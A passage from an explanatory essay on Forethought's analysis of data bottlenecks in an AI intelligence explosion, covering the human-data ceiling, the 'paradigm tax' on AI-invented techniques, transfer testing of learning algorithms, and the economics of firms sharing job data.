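The conclusion depends on each step adding about the same amount of difficulty. The table shows what happens if the added difficulty grows with each step. It assumes a milder initial acceleration, in which each step takes two thirds as long as the one before.

| Effect of the missing human data | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
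| None | 6 months | 4 months | 2.7 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 9 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| The added difficulty compounds by 50% at each step | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |

In the last row, progress never accelerates. Forethought expects a constant effect because the existing stock of human data is equally useless for every step above the ceiling. That seems right about existing data, but checking data could also get harder as the work gets further beyond what people understand. On the other hand, training data in many areas is already close to the ceiling. Forethought thinks the effect is probably small if progress in those areas has not slowed, and AI's recent progress in programming shows little sign of slowing.

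### Learning techniques that no human has written about

The other problem, which Forethought calls the paradigm tax, arises when AI systems invent techniques of their own. Today's models understand the Transformer largely because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it. If an AI system invented something equally important, no such material would exist for it. An AI that matched human researchers on familiar techniques might fall behind them on its own inventions.

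Adding a paper about the new technique to the next model's training data would help a little, but models learn too inefficiently to master a difficult idea from a few documents. The AI systems would have to write many varied examples, or practise the technique across thousands of copies at once. Companies might instead avoid some promising techniques because teaching them would cost too much. Either choice would make progress slower than predicted by forecasts that ignore the problem.

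Forethought thinks better learning methods would eventually remove this burden, and would be surprised if the ceiling and the paradigm tax together more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion. One reader suggested that progress might not be able to accelerate on its own until AI systems learn about as efficiently as people, because researchers have to keep developing new judgement as their field changes. If so, the efficient learning algorithm would have to exist before the explosion could begin, whereas Forethought expects the explosion to produce it.

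### Whether a closed laboratory can tell that it is improving

Reed doubts that AI systems working inside a data centre could tell whether they were getting better at tasks outside it, or which of several learning algorithms was best. For example, a model might design a successor that scores higher on a test of political skill, but no one would know whether the successor could win an election until it ran in one.

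Forethought replies that learning algorithms transfer better than trained models, and it suggests a way to test whether a particular algorithm will transfer. Researchers could develop the algorithm on one set of digital tasks, such as programming and mathematics, then try it on very different ones, such as an online game, specialist accounting software or a badly designed government computer system. If it learned all of those quickly, it would probably learn physical and commercial tasks too. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savannah without any such testing, and it still turned out to work for mathematics.

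The reply is a strong answer to the claim that a closed laboratory could never recognise a better algorithm. It's a weaker answer to Reed's point about individual jobs, because many jobs give feedback that is slow, rare or misleading, while digital tasks usually give it quickly. An algorithm could learn accounting software in an hour and still need years of results to learn which long-term investments pay off.

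Forethought sees several ways AI might come to learn as efficiently as humans. Researchers might improve training from scratch, though Forethought is unsure that this alone would be enough. They might let a model build up new skills while it works, without changing its parameters, or have it generate many practice examples from a little real data. An explosion would also let companies search for entirely new kinds of AI. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* likewise reports that efficient learning will probably require new paradigms, and that optimists expect them soon because humans show that such learning is possible.

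### Learning ordinary jobs after an explosion

An efficient algorithm would still need some examples of each job. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI systems would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Jobs unique to one organisation would take longer, since an AI would have to follow the one person who does them.

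The owners of the data might refuse to share it. Business customers currently want a promise that AI companies will never train on their data, because competitors could learn a firm's methods from the resulting model. Forethought expects many firms to allow training if the model is reserved for their own use.

Selling the data outright could fail even when everybody would gain. In Forethought's example, three firms each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry's profits would rise to $9, or $3 each if split equally. If only two sold, profits would be $5, but the third firm could demand $4 of that because its data had become scarce. Each firm would therefore prefer to hold out while the others sold, and the deal might never happen.

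Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion. Even if an explosion ended in mid-2028, that year would extend beyond the two-year period.
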